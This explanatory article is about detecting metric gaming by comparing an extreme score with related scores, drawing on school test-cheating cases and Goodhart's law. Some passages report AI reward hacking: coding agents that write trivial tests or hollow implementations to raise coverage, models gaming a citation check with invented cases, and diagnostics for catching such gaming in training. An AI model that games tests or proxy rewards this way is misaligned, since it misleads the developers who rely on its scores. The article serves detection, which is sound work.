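# When one score is extreme and related scores are ordinary: how good a sign of metric gaming?

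## What the sign is and why it might work

Metric gaming means raising a score without raising the quality it is meant to measure. A teacher can do this by correcting pupils' answer sheets after an exam, and a company can do it by training a language model on a benchmark's own questions. Measures of related skills usually rise and fall together, so one way to look for gaming is to compare a very high score with scores for related skills. If a school comes first in its state in mathematics but has average reading scores, people start to wonder whether mathematical skill produced the result. The comparison is easy to make, since it often needs only existing scores. It can also mislead, because several things besides gaming can make a score differ from related ones.

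### Wilbur Elementary School

Massachusetts tests its pupils every spring with the MCAS (Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System) and sorts the results into four categories, "advanced", "proficient", "needs improvement" and "warning". In the 2010 results, Wilbur Elementary School in Somerset had the best fifth-grade mathematics scores in the state. According to CBS News' *Education Officials Investigate Somerset MCAS Scores* (2010), 79 percent of its fifth-graders scored "advanced". None scored in the bottom two categories, although more than half of the class had done so two years before.

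A school's results do not normally change that much. The Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *2010 MCAS Results* (2010) presented statewide gains in mathematics of one to five percentage points, depending on the grade, as a success.

The state's inquiry began with a parent's accusation. In April 2011 the education commissioner voided the results of all 74 mathematics exams taken at the school, citing a "decidedly higher number of erasures than the state average", as WBUR's *Mass. Invalidates Test Results At Somerset School* (2011) reported. CBS News' *State Tosses Out More Of Somerset School's MCAS Scores* (2011) reports that investigators found someone had erased pupils' responses and put in correct answers that were illogical or did not fit the pupils' earlier work. The state then also threw out the English and science scores, for violations of "test administration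 and security". The superintendent had said after the first decision that nothing indicated wrongdoing by staff.

The table compares Wilbur's published results with the state averages. The averages come from *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System Results of Spring 2010*, a report by the Boston school district's Office of Research, Assessment and Evaluation.

| Share scoring "proficient" or better, 2010 | Wilbur | Massachusetts |
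| --- | --- | --- |
| Grade 5 mathematics | 100% | 55% |
| Grade 3 mathematics | 100% | 65% |
| Grade 5 English | not in the news reports | 63% |
| Grade 5 science | not in the news reports | 53% |

The record does not support treating Wilbur as a clear example of one extreme score among ordinary ones. The news reports on the case give no English or science results for the school, so they do not show whether mathematics stood out from the other subjects. The third-grade mathematics figure, from Oakes (2011) in *Education Commissioner*, was as extreme as the fifth-grade one. The ordinary score in this case comes from the same pupils two years earlier.

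### Terms

A measure assigns a number to each case. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call a measure a **metric** once somebody uses it to make decisions. For example, the share of pupils scoring "proficient" is a metric when a state ranks schools by it.

The **standard deviation** expresses how widely scores spread around their average: take each score's distance from the average, square it, average the squares and take the square root. Four invented schools that score 50, 50, 70 and 70 have an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. A **z-score** restates a single score in those units,

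$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{average}}{\text{standard deviation}},$$

so a fifth school with a score of 90, measured against those four, has a z-score of 3.

**Correlation** measures how closely two metrics move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the average, across all cases, of each case's z-score on one metric multiplied by its z-score on the other. If mathematics and English had a correlation of 0.6 across schools and a straight-line relation, schools two standard deviations above average in mathematics would score, on average, 1.2 standard deviations above average in English.

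The **target metric** is the score under suspicion, usually the one that is rewarded. At Wilbur that was fifth-grade mathematics. A **companion metric** is another measure that normally rises and falls with the target, such as the same pupils' English score. The **gap** is the actual target score minus the score expected from the companion metrics, based on how they relate to the target in a reference group such as the state's other elementary schools.

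Gaming does not require dishonesty. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which deals with AI agents that write software, gives the example of an instruction to maximise test coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run. An agent can comply by writing tests that run the lines but pass trivially, without checking the logic. This raises coverage without making the program more reliable.

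Two further terms come from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a program (the agent) by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The **true objective** is what the developers want, and the **proxy reward** is the number they train on in its place. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on models that reason about law, describes an automatic check which shows how the two can differ. The check accepts a legal citation if its volume, year and page fall within the bounds of a known American series of law reports. A model trained to pass that check would have plausible-looking citations as its proxy reward. The true objective would be citations of real cases, and an invented case with a sensible page number passes. (The paper uses the check only as a diagnostic, at best a fast filter before a database search.)

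### The argument and its two premises

A shared ability raises several measures at once, but gaming usually acts on one measure and so leaves a gap between that score and the related ones.

Ordinary strong schools illustrate the first step. At one Massachusetts elementary school in 2009, 70 percent of fifth-graders scored "advanced" in mathematics, against 22 percent statewide. The same children were also far ahead in English (57 percent against 15) and science (47 against 17). Whatever made them good at one subject, whether teaching, home background or selection, seems to have helped with the others.

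Farrington Elementary School in Augusta, Maine, where the state voided the mathematics scores, is an example of the second step. The state's letter, quoted in the Press Herald, describes mathematical reference sheets and posters in two testing rooms, and pupils' accounts of teachers giving mini-lessons on test items. A poster of formulas would not help pupils with a reading passage, and the superintendent said that the English results were unaffected. The case illustrates only how narrow an exploit can be, because the accounts of it do not show that the school's mathematics scores were unusually high.

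A little algebra makes the third step precise. Write the target score $T$ and the companion score $C$ as sums of parts, and assume for simplicity that the shared ability $A$ counts equally in both:

$$T = A + S_T + E_T + M_T + X_T$$

$$C = A + S_C + E_C + M_C + X_C$$

Here $S$ is skill specific to that one test, $E$ is luck on the day, $M$ is any quirk in how the test measured or scored the pupils, and $X$ is whatever an exploit added. Subtract the second line from the first and $A$ drops out:

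$$T - C = (S_T - S_C) + (E_T - E_C) + (M_T - M_C) + (X_T - X_C)$$

The method's appeal is that it does not penalise a school for being good. The pupils' shared ability, however high, contributes nothing to the difference.

The cancellation assumes that the companions draw on the same ability as the target and do not share the exploit. If $C$ drew on a different ability, $A$ would not drop out, and a school could show a large gap just by being good at what the target measures. If $X_C$ is as large as $X_T$, the exploit cancels too, and the gap disappears even though both scores are false. At Wilbur, for example, the state voided every mathematics exam, so a comparison of fifth-grade with third-grade mathematics would have compared two discredited scores and shown nothing odd.

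These premises lead to different choices of companion score. Third-grade mathematics resembles fifth-grade mathematics more than English does, so it is the better companion under the first premise. That resemblance also makes it the worse companion under the second, because the two mathematics tests share a subject, a building, and perhaps the people who handle the answer sheets.

The normal relation between two tests can also change without any exploit. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, which help on two correlated tests. The training changes one of the factors that made the scores move together, so the remaining correlation depends on other factors and is probably lower. A prediction of that class's score based on a reference group without such training would use the wrong relation.

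*Better Call Reward* applies the same reasoning over time within a single training run, using the true objective as the companion score where someone can measure it separately. One of its diagnostics is the correlation between proxy reward and true reward over a sliding window of recent outputs. This correlation should stay near 1 in a healthy run, and it drifts to 0 or below when the model games the proxy. Another diagnostic, the "regret gap", is the rise in proxy reward since the start of training minus the rise that the true reward would predict. The conversion rate between the two rewards comes from the first tenth of training, so it is valid only if no gaming has begun by then. Using a reference group of schools requires a similar assumption, that most of its members are honest.

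### Four explanations of a gap

The four brackets left after the subtraction correspond to four explanations. A gap alone isn't enough to tell which explanation applies, and more than one can apply at once.

The most mundane explanation is a change in how the target was measured or scored. In 2011 a testing contractor's error understated the results of Martha's Vineyard Regional High School. Correcting it raised the share of pupils at "proficient" or better from 86 to 91 percent in mathematics and from 87 to 90 percent in English, according to MV Times (2011). The error lowered results in both subjects, so most of it would cancel in a comparison between them, but an error in only one subject would not. A new version of a test also distorts comparisons across years. When Massachusetts redesigned the MCAS, the state told parents that the new scores were not comparable with earlier ones, according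 to a school notice, GLCPS's *STATE EDUCATION COMMISSIONER TO PARENTS ON MCAS SCORES*.

Chance affects results most when few pupils are tested. The results of Chilmark School, also on Martha's Vineyard, appeared to drop significantly in 2011, and administrators told the MV Times that a few pupils' low scores might account for it. Wilbur had 28 fifth-graders, so each child moved the percentage by about three and a half points. Luck could explain a modest jump at a school that size, but hardly one in which more than half of a class left the bottom two categories at once. The highest score in a state is also probably due partly to good luck, so related scores will tend to look more ordinary (regression to the mean).

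Specialisation is real skill that does not extend to what the related scores measure, as when a school has one outstanding mathematics teacher and ordinary teaching in other subjects. This complicates the argument because specialisation, like gaming, produces a gap between the target score and the related ones, and a larger sample will not remove it.

The remaining explanation is gaming, which officials cannot always distinguish from the others, even with access to the test papers. At Blackstone Elementary School in Boston, an eight-month inquiry into the 2010 mathematics scores of three grades found them questionable enough to void. The state still could not conclude whether anyone had tampered with the tests, or identify the source of the irregularities, according to CBS News' *MCAS Irregularities Found In Boston's Blackstone Elementary*. At Wilbur, the state had evidence other than the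 scores, namely erasure counts and answers that did not follow from the pupils' own working.

### Goodhart's law and extreme scores

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. His original version, which Manheim and Garrabrant quote, was that a pattern found in statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from Strathern, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) notes. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the law into four mechanisms. Two of these, the regressional and the extremal, explain why a metric diverges from its goal at extreme values even if nobody games it.

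**Regressional Goodhart** requires only an imperfect metric. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the metric $M$ equals the goal $G$ plus random noise. Selecting cases with a high $M$ favors both high $G$ and lucky noise, so the true value is predictably lower than the score. If goal and noise are normally distributed with mean zero and equal spread, a case that scores 4 units above average has, on average, a true value of 2. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect "cannot be avoided". We should therefore expect some gap between score and true value for the top scorer in any ranking, and only a gap larger than this is informative.

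How much larger depends on how the errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also treats the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy, and analyses what happens as one selects ever higher proxy scores. The result depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how often very large values occur. As the discrepancy's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases falls towards zero, and further selection becomes useless. With a heavier tail still, the correlation turns negative, and pushing the proxy higher makes the expected goal worse. Gaming plausibly produces heavy-tailed errors, since altering an answer sheet can add far more to a score than a lucky guess can. If so, false scores should be concentrated at the very top of a ranking.

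**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when the relation between metric and goal at extreme values differs from the one people learned from ordinary cases. They may have fitted a simple rule that was only roughly right in the range they had seen, or different processes may operate further out. One example in the paper is a wind gauge that reads too low beyond its design limits, so the usual link between measured wind and damage fails in a storm. With school percentages, no school can exceed 100 percent "proficient", so the line connecting mathematics to English has to bend somewhere below that. An expected score for a school like Wilbur is therefore an extrapolation, and part of any gap between the expected and actual scores may come from error in the prediction.

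Later writers use the labels more loosely. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* calls a case extremal when pushing the proxy past some threshold makes the true outcome worse. It includes 2,243 recorded agent runs with "hollow" implementations in this category, along with the trivial tests described earlier. Many of these cases would count as gaming in the sense used here, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal variant can arise from selection alone.

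How strongly a metric is optimised also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a version of the law for agents that maximise a proxy reward. A sufficiently capable agent brings about catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. With a suitable proxy, however, an agent of sufficiently limited capability can still improve on the present state. A metric that worked well under weak optimisation may therefore fail under stronger optimisation, even if the metric itself hasn't changed.

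Gaming mostly falls under the other two mechanisms, the causal and the adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant's example of "metric manipulation" is a teacher who changes test scores, which breaks the link between scores and learning because the learning stays the same. They class the case as adversarial when the teacher is responding to an incentive set by a regulator. Neither mechanism needs an extreme value. A teacher who raises a weak class's scores to the state average has gamed the test just as much as one who raises them to first place, but nobody would think to compare an average score with related ones.

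## Choosing the companion measures

A school's mathematics score can look suspicious beside one companion measure and ordinary beside another, so the choice of companion matters a lot. A good companion draws on the same skill as the target, can't be inflated by the same exploit, carries no reward for anyone who could game it, and is reliable. Few measures have all four properties.

### The four requirements

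Some measures seem related to the target but draw on a different skill. THE Journal's *Research* (2013) describes a study of 1,367 eighth-graders in Boston by neuroscientists at MIT and other institutions. Some schools raised their pupils' scores on the MCAS, the Massachusetts state test, without comparable gains in abstract reasoning. If an investigator used the reasoning test as a companion measure, the gap at those schools would be poor evidence of gaming, because teaching children more mathematics does not necessarily make them better at abstract puzzles.

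Some exploits also raise the companion score. Mathematics drills don't affect reading scores, but a teacher who corrects students' answer sheets might raise both, since a teacher who has the mathematics sheets often has the reading sheets too. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) found that Chicago classrooms with signs of cheating in one subject tended to have them in other subjects. A score in another subject is therefore less useful for detecting fraud than for detecting drilling.

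A reward matters only if it goes to someone who can game the score. The ACT, an American college-admissions test, is important to the pupils who take it, but a school that earns bonuses for its state test results has much less reason to interfere with the ACT. The absence of rewards isn't enough to make a test a good companion measure, though. Phelps (2010), in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, re-examined reports from the late 1980s which suggested that educators were widely manipulating standardised tests. Researchers had cited these reports as evidence that high stakes inflate scores. Phelps found no such evidence in the data, and if anything found more artificial gains where stakes were absent. If he is right, an unrewarded test with lax security is a bad companion measure.

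The usual companion for American state tests is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test of a sample of pupils in each state. It does well on rewards because no school receives its own NAEP score, so no school can gain by raising one. It also does well on security because trained outsiders run the sessions rather than class teachers, although in the state-level programme these outsiders may work for the local district.

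NAEP is less strong on reliability, the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences rather than error. It typically tests about 1,750 pupils in some 100 schools for each state, subject and grade. That is enough for a fair estimate of a state's average, but a change over two years is small and carries the sampling error of both years. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) reports that the reliability of a state's two-year NAEP change is about 0.45, so more than half of the variation in these changes is error.

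Who takes the companion test also matters. Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose between 1994 and 1998, but the exclusion of pupils with disabilities from the 1998 test raised doubts about the gain. Hoff (1999) reported in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* that a researcher compared the excluded children with similar pupils who had taken the state's own reading test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. The researcher used the state test to check NAEP, although NAEP is usually used to check state tests.

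### Close and distant companions

A short calculation shows when a close companion's better predictions outweigh the risk that it shares the exploit.

Suppose the target and the companion are both z-scores with correlation $r$ and a straight-line relation among honest schools. The expected target score is then $r$ times the companion score, and honest schools scatter around it with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Now let an exploit add $X$ to the target and a fraction $f$ of that, $fX$, to the companion. The expected score rises by $rfX$, so the exploit widens the gap by only $X - rfX$. An investigator can see it to the extent that this is large compared with the ordinary scatter:

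$$\text{visibility} = \frac{X(1 - rf)}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}$$

An exploit that raises a score by one standard deviation has a visibility of 1.15 against a distant companion ($r = 0.5$) that it doesn't affect. Against a close companion ($r = 0.8$), its visibility is 1.67 if it doesn't affect the companion and 0.33 if it raises both scores equally. The close companion is therefore the better choice only if the exploit raises the companion score by less than about two-fifths as much as it raises the gamed score.

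Investigators rarely know $f$ in advance, so they can use a close and a distant companion together. A gap against both is more informative than a gap against only one. If only the distant companion shows a gap, the exploit may have raised the close companion's score too, or the school may be good at whatever the original test and the close companion both measure.

The table applies the four requirements to the companions available for a school.

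| Companion | Same skill? | Out of the exploit's reach? | Unrewarded? | Reliable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another subject, same pupils | Partly | Yes for subject drills, often no for altered answer sheets | Only if the subject does not count towards the school's rating | About as reliable as the target |
| Same subject, another grade | Yes, at another level | Often no, because staff and methods overlap | Usually not | Depends on a different group of children |
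| Same subject and pupils, a year later | Yes | Yes, unless the next teacher games too | Usually not | Good, but a year late |
| Low-stakes test of the same content | As far as the content overlaps | Mostly, if outsiders run it | Yes | Depends on the sample and on pupils' effort |

The same pupils' scores a year later are useful because real learning partly lasts, while the gain from an altered answer sheet should vanish once the children move to an honest teacher. In Chicago, Jacob and Levitt found that among classrooms with large gains, pupils in those with suspicious answer patterns did much worse on the following year's tests. But officials often have to act before the later scores exist, as they did when choosing classrooms for a retest in spring 2002.

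### Gains that did not carry over

Researchers have mostly used low-stakes tests to study whole states and cities, comparing gains rather than single scores. The same reasoning applies to gains. If pupils in a state read better than they did four years ago, their scores should have risen on more than one reading test.

Texas was the best-known case. From 1994 the state gave its Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) in reading and mathematics in seven grades. Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the results affected how teachers and principals were evaluated and, in some cases, paid. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000), Klein, Hamilton and colleagues at the research organisation RAND compared these gains with the state's gains on NAEP. They measured each gain as an effect size, the change in the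 average score divided by the standard deviation of scores.

Between 1994 and 1998, the fourth-grade reading gain on NAEP was 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, roughly in line with the rest of the country. The gain on the TAAS was about two to three times as large, between 0.31 and 0.49 depending on the group. The pattern was similar in eighth-grade mathematics, where NAEP gains were only slightly above the national ones but TAAS gains were very large.

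Texas looks better in fourth-grade mathematics. Its NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, substantially more than in the nation as a whole, so some of the claimed improvement was apparently real. TAAS gains were still much larger, although they cover 1994 to 1998, which only partly overlaps the NAEP period.

The two tests also showed different trends in the gap between white and black pupils, which grew slightly on NAEP but shrank on the TAAS. By 1998 the TAAS gap was about half the NAEP gap. Klein and colleagues point out that a ceiling could have produced some of the narrowing, since a test can't measure how much further ahead pupils are once they answer nearly everything correctly. But a ceiling also holds down the measured TAAS gains, which makes the main discrepancy harder to explain.

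Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* set this paper against another RAND study, in which Grissmer and colleagues had praised Texas's NAEP results. According to Klein and colleagues, the Grissmer study found that, after adjustment for demographic differences, Texas pupils scored higher on NAEP than pupils elsewhere. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because a state can have good NAEP scores for its population and still report state-test gains that NAEP does not confirm.

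Older pupils in Texas also took the TASP, a test of readiness for college that could serve as another companion measure. Haney reports in *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education* that the share of pupils passing all three parts of the TAAS graduation test rose by 20 percent between 1994 and 1997, while the share passing all three parts of the TASP fell from 65.2 to 43.3 percent. This is weaker evidence than the NAEP comparison, because a change in who took the TASP could account for part of the fall, and pass rates depend on where each test sets its pass mark.

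Kentucky's test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), was partly a performance assessment, which asks pupils to produce work and not just choose among answers. Reformers hoped that such tests would be worth teaching to. The state rewarded or penalised schools largely on changes in their scores. In a 1998 RAND report, *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Koretz and Barron found that fourth- and eighth-graders made large gains in KIRIS mathematics between 1992 and 1994. Their NAEP gains were about a quarter as large, and typical of other states. High-school pupils' large KIRIS gains in mathematics and reading did not appear in their ACT scores at all, and in science their ACT gain was one-fifth of their KIRIS gain.

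The ACT is a less closely related companion measure than NAEP, because it measures readiness for college and only some pupils take it. If it had been the only comparison, those differences could reasonably have explained the mismatch in results. The NAEP result for younger pupils makes that explanation less convincing.

Chicago provides the most detailed study, because researchers there could follow individual children. In 1996–97 the city's schools introduced penalties tied to the Iowa Test of Basic Skills (ITBS). Third-, sixth- and eighth-graders had to reach a minimum score in reading and mathematics or attend summer school, and those who failed again repeated the grade. The district also put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their pupils reached national norms in reading, which affected 71 elementary schools with over 45,000 pupils in the first year.

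In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, Jacob (2002) used pupils' records going back to 1990 to look for a break in the trend when the policy began. He adjusted for pupils' race, family circumstances and earlier scores, and compared Chicago with other large Midwestern cities. ITBS scores rose much more than the earlier trend or the other cities' results would predict, with the largest gains in low-achieving schools. Scores on the state's low-stakes exam, the Illinois Goals Assessment Program, showed no comparable jump.

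Jacob also compared reading and mathematics with science and social studies, which did not count towards promotion or probation. Scores in science and social studies rose significantly more slowly, which fits his finding that teachers moved effort away from low-stakes subjects. This shift in effort is a problem when an unrewarded subject is used as a companion measure. If a teacher moves an hour from science to mathematics, pupils may learn more mathematics and less science, and the gap between the two scores will widen even though both are accurate.

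### Recent comparisons

The discrepancy between state tests and NAEP has shrunk but not disappeared. The 2026 paper by reardon and colleagues compares 628 pairs of two-year changes between 2009 and 2024, matched by state, grade and subject and excluding the pandemic interval of 2019 to 2022. State tests showed gains about 0.05 standard deviations larger than NAEP did. Earlier studies had found a difference of 0.08, both in 26 states between 2003 and 2005 and in four states in the 1990s. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007), the source of the 1990s figure, found considerable inflation in states with quite different testing systems. By the same measure, the excess in Texas's fourth-grade reading scores was 0.09 to 0.17 every two years.

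A state whose own test shows slightly more progress than NAEP is therefore not unusual. If the expected score left out this average difference, most states would look as if they were gaming. The typical error in one state's two-year NAEP change is also about 0.05, so for a single state over a single interval, NAEP's sampling error alone could produce a discrepancy of the average size.

Before the main analysis, the researchers also checked whether unnoticed changes in the state test could explain very large discrepancies. They took cases in which the state and NAEP changes differed by more than 0.15, mixed in ordinary cases with differences below 0.05, and searched old documents without knowing which were which. They found a small number of test changes, all among the large discrepancies, so some of the most extreme gaps between the two tests had a mundane cause that was documented in the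 manuals.

### When two scores agree too well

Klein and colleagues began to look into Texas because of an odd result in a smaller study. In spring 1997 they gave three extra tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 schools who had taken the TAAS a few weeks earlier. Two tests came from the Stanford 9, a commercial test. One was multiple-choice science and the other was mathematics with written answers. In the third, pupils carried out science experiments and wrote about them. They then calculated the correlations between the tests twice, once across pupils and once across the schools' average scores.

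| Pair of measures | Across pupils | Across 20 schools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford science and Stanford mathematics | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| TAAS mathematics and Stanford mathematics | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| TAAS mathematics and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Subsidised school lunches and Stanford mathematics | −0.10 | −0.72 |
| Subsidised school lunches and TAAS mathematics | −0.08 | 0.13 |

Correlations between tests normally rise when researchers average scores by school, because the luck of individual children cancels out. The correlations among the extra tests did rise, but those between the TAAS and the extra tests fell. Pupils who did well on the TAAS tended to do well on the extra tests, yet a school's average on the TAAS barely predicted its average on another mathematics test.

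TAAS mathematics scores also lacked the expected relation with poverty. Across the 20 schools, average scores on the extra tests were lower in schools with a larger share of pupils in the subsidised lunch programme, which is what researchers usually find. TAAS mathematics scores were high both in schools with few poor pupils and in schools with many, and lower in the schools in between.

This pattern would appear if something that differed from school to school affected the TAAS but not the other tests. Intensive preparation for the TAAS could explain it, and Klein and colleagues cite a survey in which teachers at low-performing Texas schools reported more test preparation than teachers elsewhere. But they did not establish the cause, and they were reluctant to draw conclusions because their 20 schools were all in one part of the state and were not chosen to be representative. Chance also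 seems an unlikely explanation. With 20 schools, a rough 95 percent range around a correlation of 0.02 runs from −0.43 to 0.46, well below the correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 between the extra tests.

The most useful figure for choosing a companion measure is the 0.85 correlation between schools' average scores in TAAS mathematics and TAAS reading. Although the subjects differ, these averages were far more closely correlated than those from two mathematics tests. Whatever set the TAAS apart from the other tests had affected both subjects, so an investigator who compared each school's TAAS mathematics score with its TAAS reading score would have found small gaps and probably concluded that nothing was wrong.

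### Learning that does not show on the companion

Defenders of state tests can reasonably reply that a state test follows the state's curriculum, while NAEP follows a national framework. If Texas schools taught the Texas curriculum better each year, the TAAS would show the whole improvement and NAEP would show only the part that both tests cover, so some of the extra gain on the TAAS would be real learning.

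The Texas study cannot rule this out, because Klein and colleagues did not compare the content of the two tests in detail. They reasonably ask how different reading and mathematics could be in Texas from the rest of the country, but they do not measure the difference. A difference in content would also have to account for why black and Hispanic pupils gained on white pupils only on the TAAS. These pupils may have improved most on material that NAEP leaves out, but the study gives no evidence of this.

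The 2026 paper gives the objection some support. After allowing for error, it estimates the correlation between state-test and NAEP changes at between 0.74 and 0.83. That is high, but the tests could still be picking up partly different improvements. Agreement was generally lower in reading than in mathematics, possibly because some state tests of English also cover other language skills. The researchers don't attribute the average excess of 0.05 to a cause, since either better alignment with the curriculum or inflated scores would produce it.

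The objection is harder to apply to Chicago, where the roles were reversed. The city attached its penalties to the ITBS, and the companion was Illinois's own test. If the objection is right, the state test should be the better measure of what schools teach, but the ITBS gains did not appear on it.

Jacob also looked at individual questions and found that, in mathematics, pupils improved most on computation and number concepts, which the ITBS emphasises heavily. They improved little, if at all, on estimation, interpreting data and multi-step problems. This supports a limited version of the objection, because the children probably did get better at computation, and a companion measure with less computation would understate that. But a general improvement in mathematics should have raised scores on the other kinds of question too.

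In reading, by contrast, pupils gained about equally across the skills, but gained most on questions near the end of the exam, after Jacob allowed for how hard the questions were. He takes this as a sign that pupils were trying harder and for longer. Effort complicates any comparison with a low-stakes test. Klein and colleagues argue that low effort on NAEP should be fairly constant over time and so not distort gains. That may be true of NAEP, but effort on the rewarded test can rise when the rewards are introduced, creating a gap between the two tests' gains without either gaming or new knowledge.

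The most direct way to answer the curriculum objection is to make the companion measure from questions within the target test. These questions all follow the same curriculum, so a difference in curriculum can't explain a difference between two sets of them. Koretz and Barron looked for such differences within the KIRIS results and also found some signs of inflation, particularly in mathematics, though the evidence was more ambiguous than the comparison with NAEP and the ACT. Koretz and McCaffrey (2005), in *Using IRT DIF Methods to Evaluate the Validity of Score Gains*, explored a more formal version. They took a standard method for finding questions that are unexpectedly easy for one group of test-takers, given their overall ability, and adapted it to compare one year with another.

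The Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing more effective test based accountability improving validity under high stakes conditions* describes a project that would build the companion measure into the test from the start. Its "self-monitoring assessments" contain audit questions alongside the regular ones, so that researchers can identify score inflation at individual schools. This avoids a limitation of NAEP, which lacks school-level scores. Reworded or new items play a similar role in checking AI benchmarks.

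### Teaching to the test

Teachers who know what an exam looks like can prepare pupils for that specific exam. Much of what these comparisons pick up is this kind of preparation, which is neither fraud nor broad learning. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) lists two forms of it, reallocation and coaching, separately from cheating. Reallocation means moving lesson time towards what the test covers. Coaching means practising features of the test itself, such as its usual question formats.

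Coaching was easy in Texas because the state released the TAAS questions after each exam, and the next year's version used similar question types, wording and graphics. Some schools hired outside contractors to work with teachers or pupils. For *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996), Koretz, Barron and colleagues asked Kentucky teachers what explained the early gains at their own schools. The teachers had used both broad changes in instruction and focused preparation, but they gave preparation and familiarity with the test much more credit than improved knowledge or skills.

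If a teacher drops data interpretation to spend more time on long division, whether that is gaming depends on what the score is meant to measure. The higher score is accurate as a measure of computation, but it overstates what the children know if parents and officials read it as skill in mathematics, because the test samples a few topics and the pupils are now better at those than at the rest. Coaching pupils in the test's format is closer to gaming, since they gain little that they could use outside the exam. But some practice with the format would make the score more accurate for a child who knows the mathematics and fails only because the layout of a question is confusing.

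The middle case was also far larger than outright fraud in Chicago. Jacob and Levitt estimated that 3 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms cheated each year and that cheating had increased after the penalties came in, but the increase could explain only a very small part of the city's gains. An investigator who used the missing gains on the Illinois test to measure fraud would have greatly overestimated it.

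The choice of companion should depend on which problem the investigator is looking for. A companion with different questions and formats is appropriate for checking whether pupils have learned mathematics in general, because coaching for the target won't raise it much. A companion on which coaching helps just as much as on the target, such as another version of the same exam under outside supervision, is better for finding altered answer sheets. Comparing the two scores then largely removes the effect of coaching while preserving the effect of tampering.

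## Calculating how unusual the gap is

A gap between two scores means little unless the investigator knows how large such gaps usually are. Some honest schools are much better at mathematics than at English, so a gap that looks striking in one school may be common across the state. The standard method is to predict the target score from the companion score, then divide the gap between the actual and predicted scores by the usual spread of such gaps in the reference group, which gives the **standardised gap**.

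### One companion

Let $x$ be the target score and $y$ the companion score, both as z-scores, and let $r$ be their correlation in the reference group. Z-scores average zero, so a straight-line prediction of $x$ has the form $by$, where $b$ is the slope. The best slope is the one with the smallest average squared error. The averages of $x^2$ and $y^2$ are both 1 and the average of $xy$ is $r$, so

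$$\text{average of } (x - by)^2 = 1 - 2br + b^2.$$

This is smallest when $b = r$, which makes the expected score $ry$. Putting $b = r$ back into the formula leaves an average squared error of $1 - r^2$, so the usual spread of the gaps is the square root of that. The standardised gap is therefore

$$g = \frac{x - ry}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}.$$

Suppose mathematics and English have a correlation of 0.8 across a state's schools, which gives a spread of 0.6. A school scores 3 in mathematics and 0.5 in English. Its expected mathematics score is 0.4, so the gap is 2.6 and the standardised gap is 4.33. If the same school had scored 2.5 in English, its expected mathematics score would have been 2.0 and its standardised gap only 1.67.

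If the gaps follow a normal distribution, about 1 school in 130,000 has a standardised gap of 4.33 or more, and about 1 in 21 has a gap of 1.67 or more. The same mathematics score can therefore be very unusual or quite ordinary. These proportions count only positive gaps because gaming is meant to raise the target score.

The figure of 1 in 130,000 shouldn't be taken literally. It relies on the normal curve holding so far from the average that no state has enough schools to check it, and the distribution of real gaps often has heavier tails. With 1,000 reference schools, an investigator can say little more than that none of them had so large a gap. The calculation also assumes that the school was chosen at random. If it was chosen because its score was extreme, the figure needs a further correction.

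The spread of 0.6 already includes variation from innocent causes. A standardised gap of 4.33 means that the effects of these causes would have to be unusually large at this school to explain the whole gap, though they may still explain part of it.

Investigators can do this calculation without every school's results. Crawford and Garthwaite, in *Using regression equations built from summary data in the neuropsychological assessment*, show that the two averages, the two standard deviations, the correlation and the size of the reference group are enough. They wrote for neuropsychologists, who often compare a patient's test score with the score predicted from another test and may have only a published summary to work from. If a study leaves out the correlation but reports a paired t-test (a standard comparison of two averages from the same people), investigators can work out the correlation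 with a little algebra.

### Several companions

Multiple regression extends the calculation to several companions. It gives each companion a weight, again choosing the weights that make the average squared error smallest. For two companions that each have a correlation of $r$ with the target and $c$ with each other, both weights are $r/(1+c)$, and the spread is

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{2r^2}{1+c}}.$$

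Suppose the school with 3 in mathematics scored 0.5 in both English and science, and all three correlations are 0.8. The English and science scores each get a weight of 0.44, so the expected mathematics score is 0.44. Using two subjects instead of one reduces the spread from 0.60 to 0.54 and raises the standardised gap from 4.33 to 4.75.

Each additional companion score of the same kind adds less. A third one at 0.5 would raise the standardised gap to 4.96, and no number of them could raise it above 5.59, because closely correlated companions mostly repeat the same information. Companions that are less correlated with each other add more. If English and science had a correlation of only 0.6 with each other, those two alone would give a gap of 5.59.

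Combining companion scores can also hide a disagreement between them. If the school scored 0.5 in English but 2.5 in science, the standardised gap would be 4.33 against English, 1.67 against science and 3.10 against both. The combined gap looks moderately suspicious, but calculating the separate gaps as well gives a more useful finding, that only the science score supports the mathematics score.

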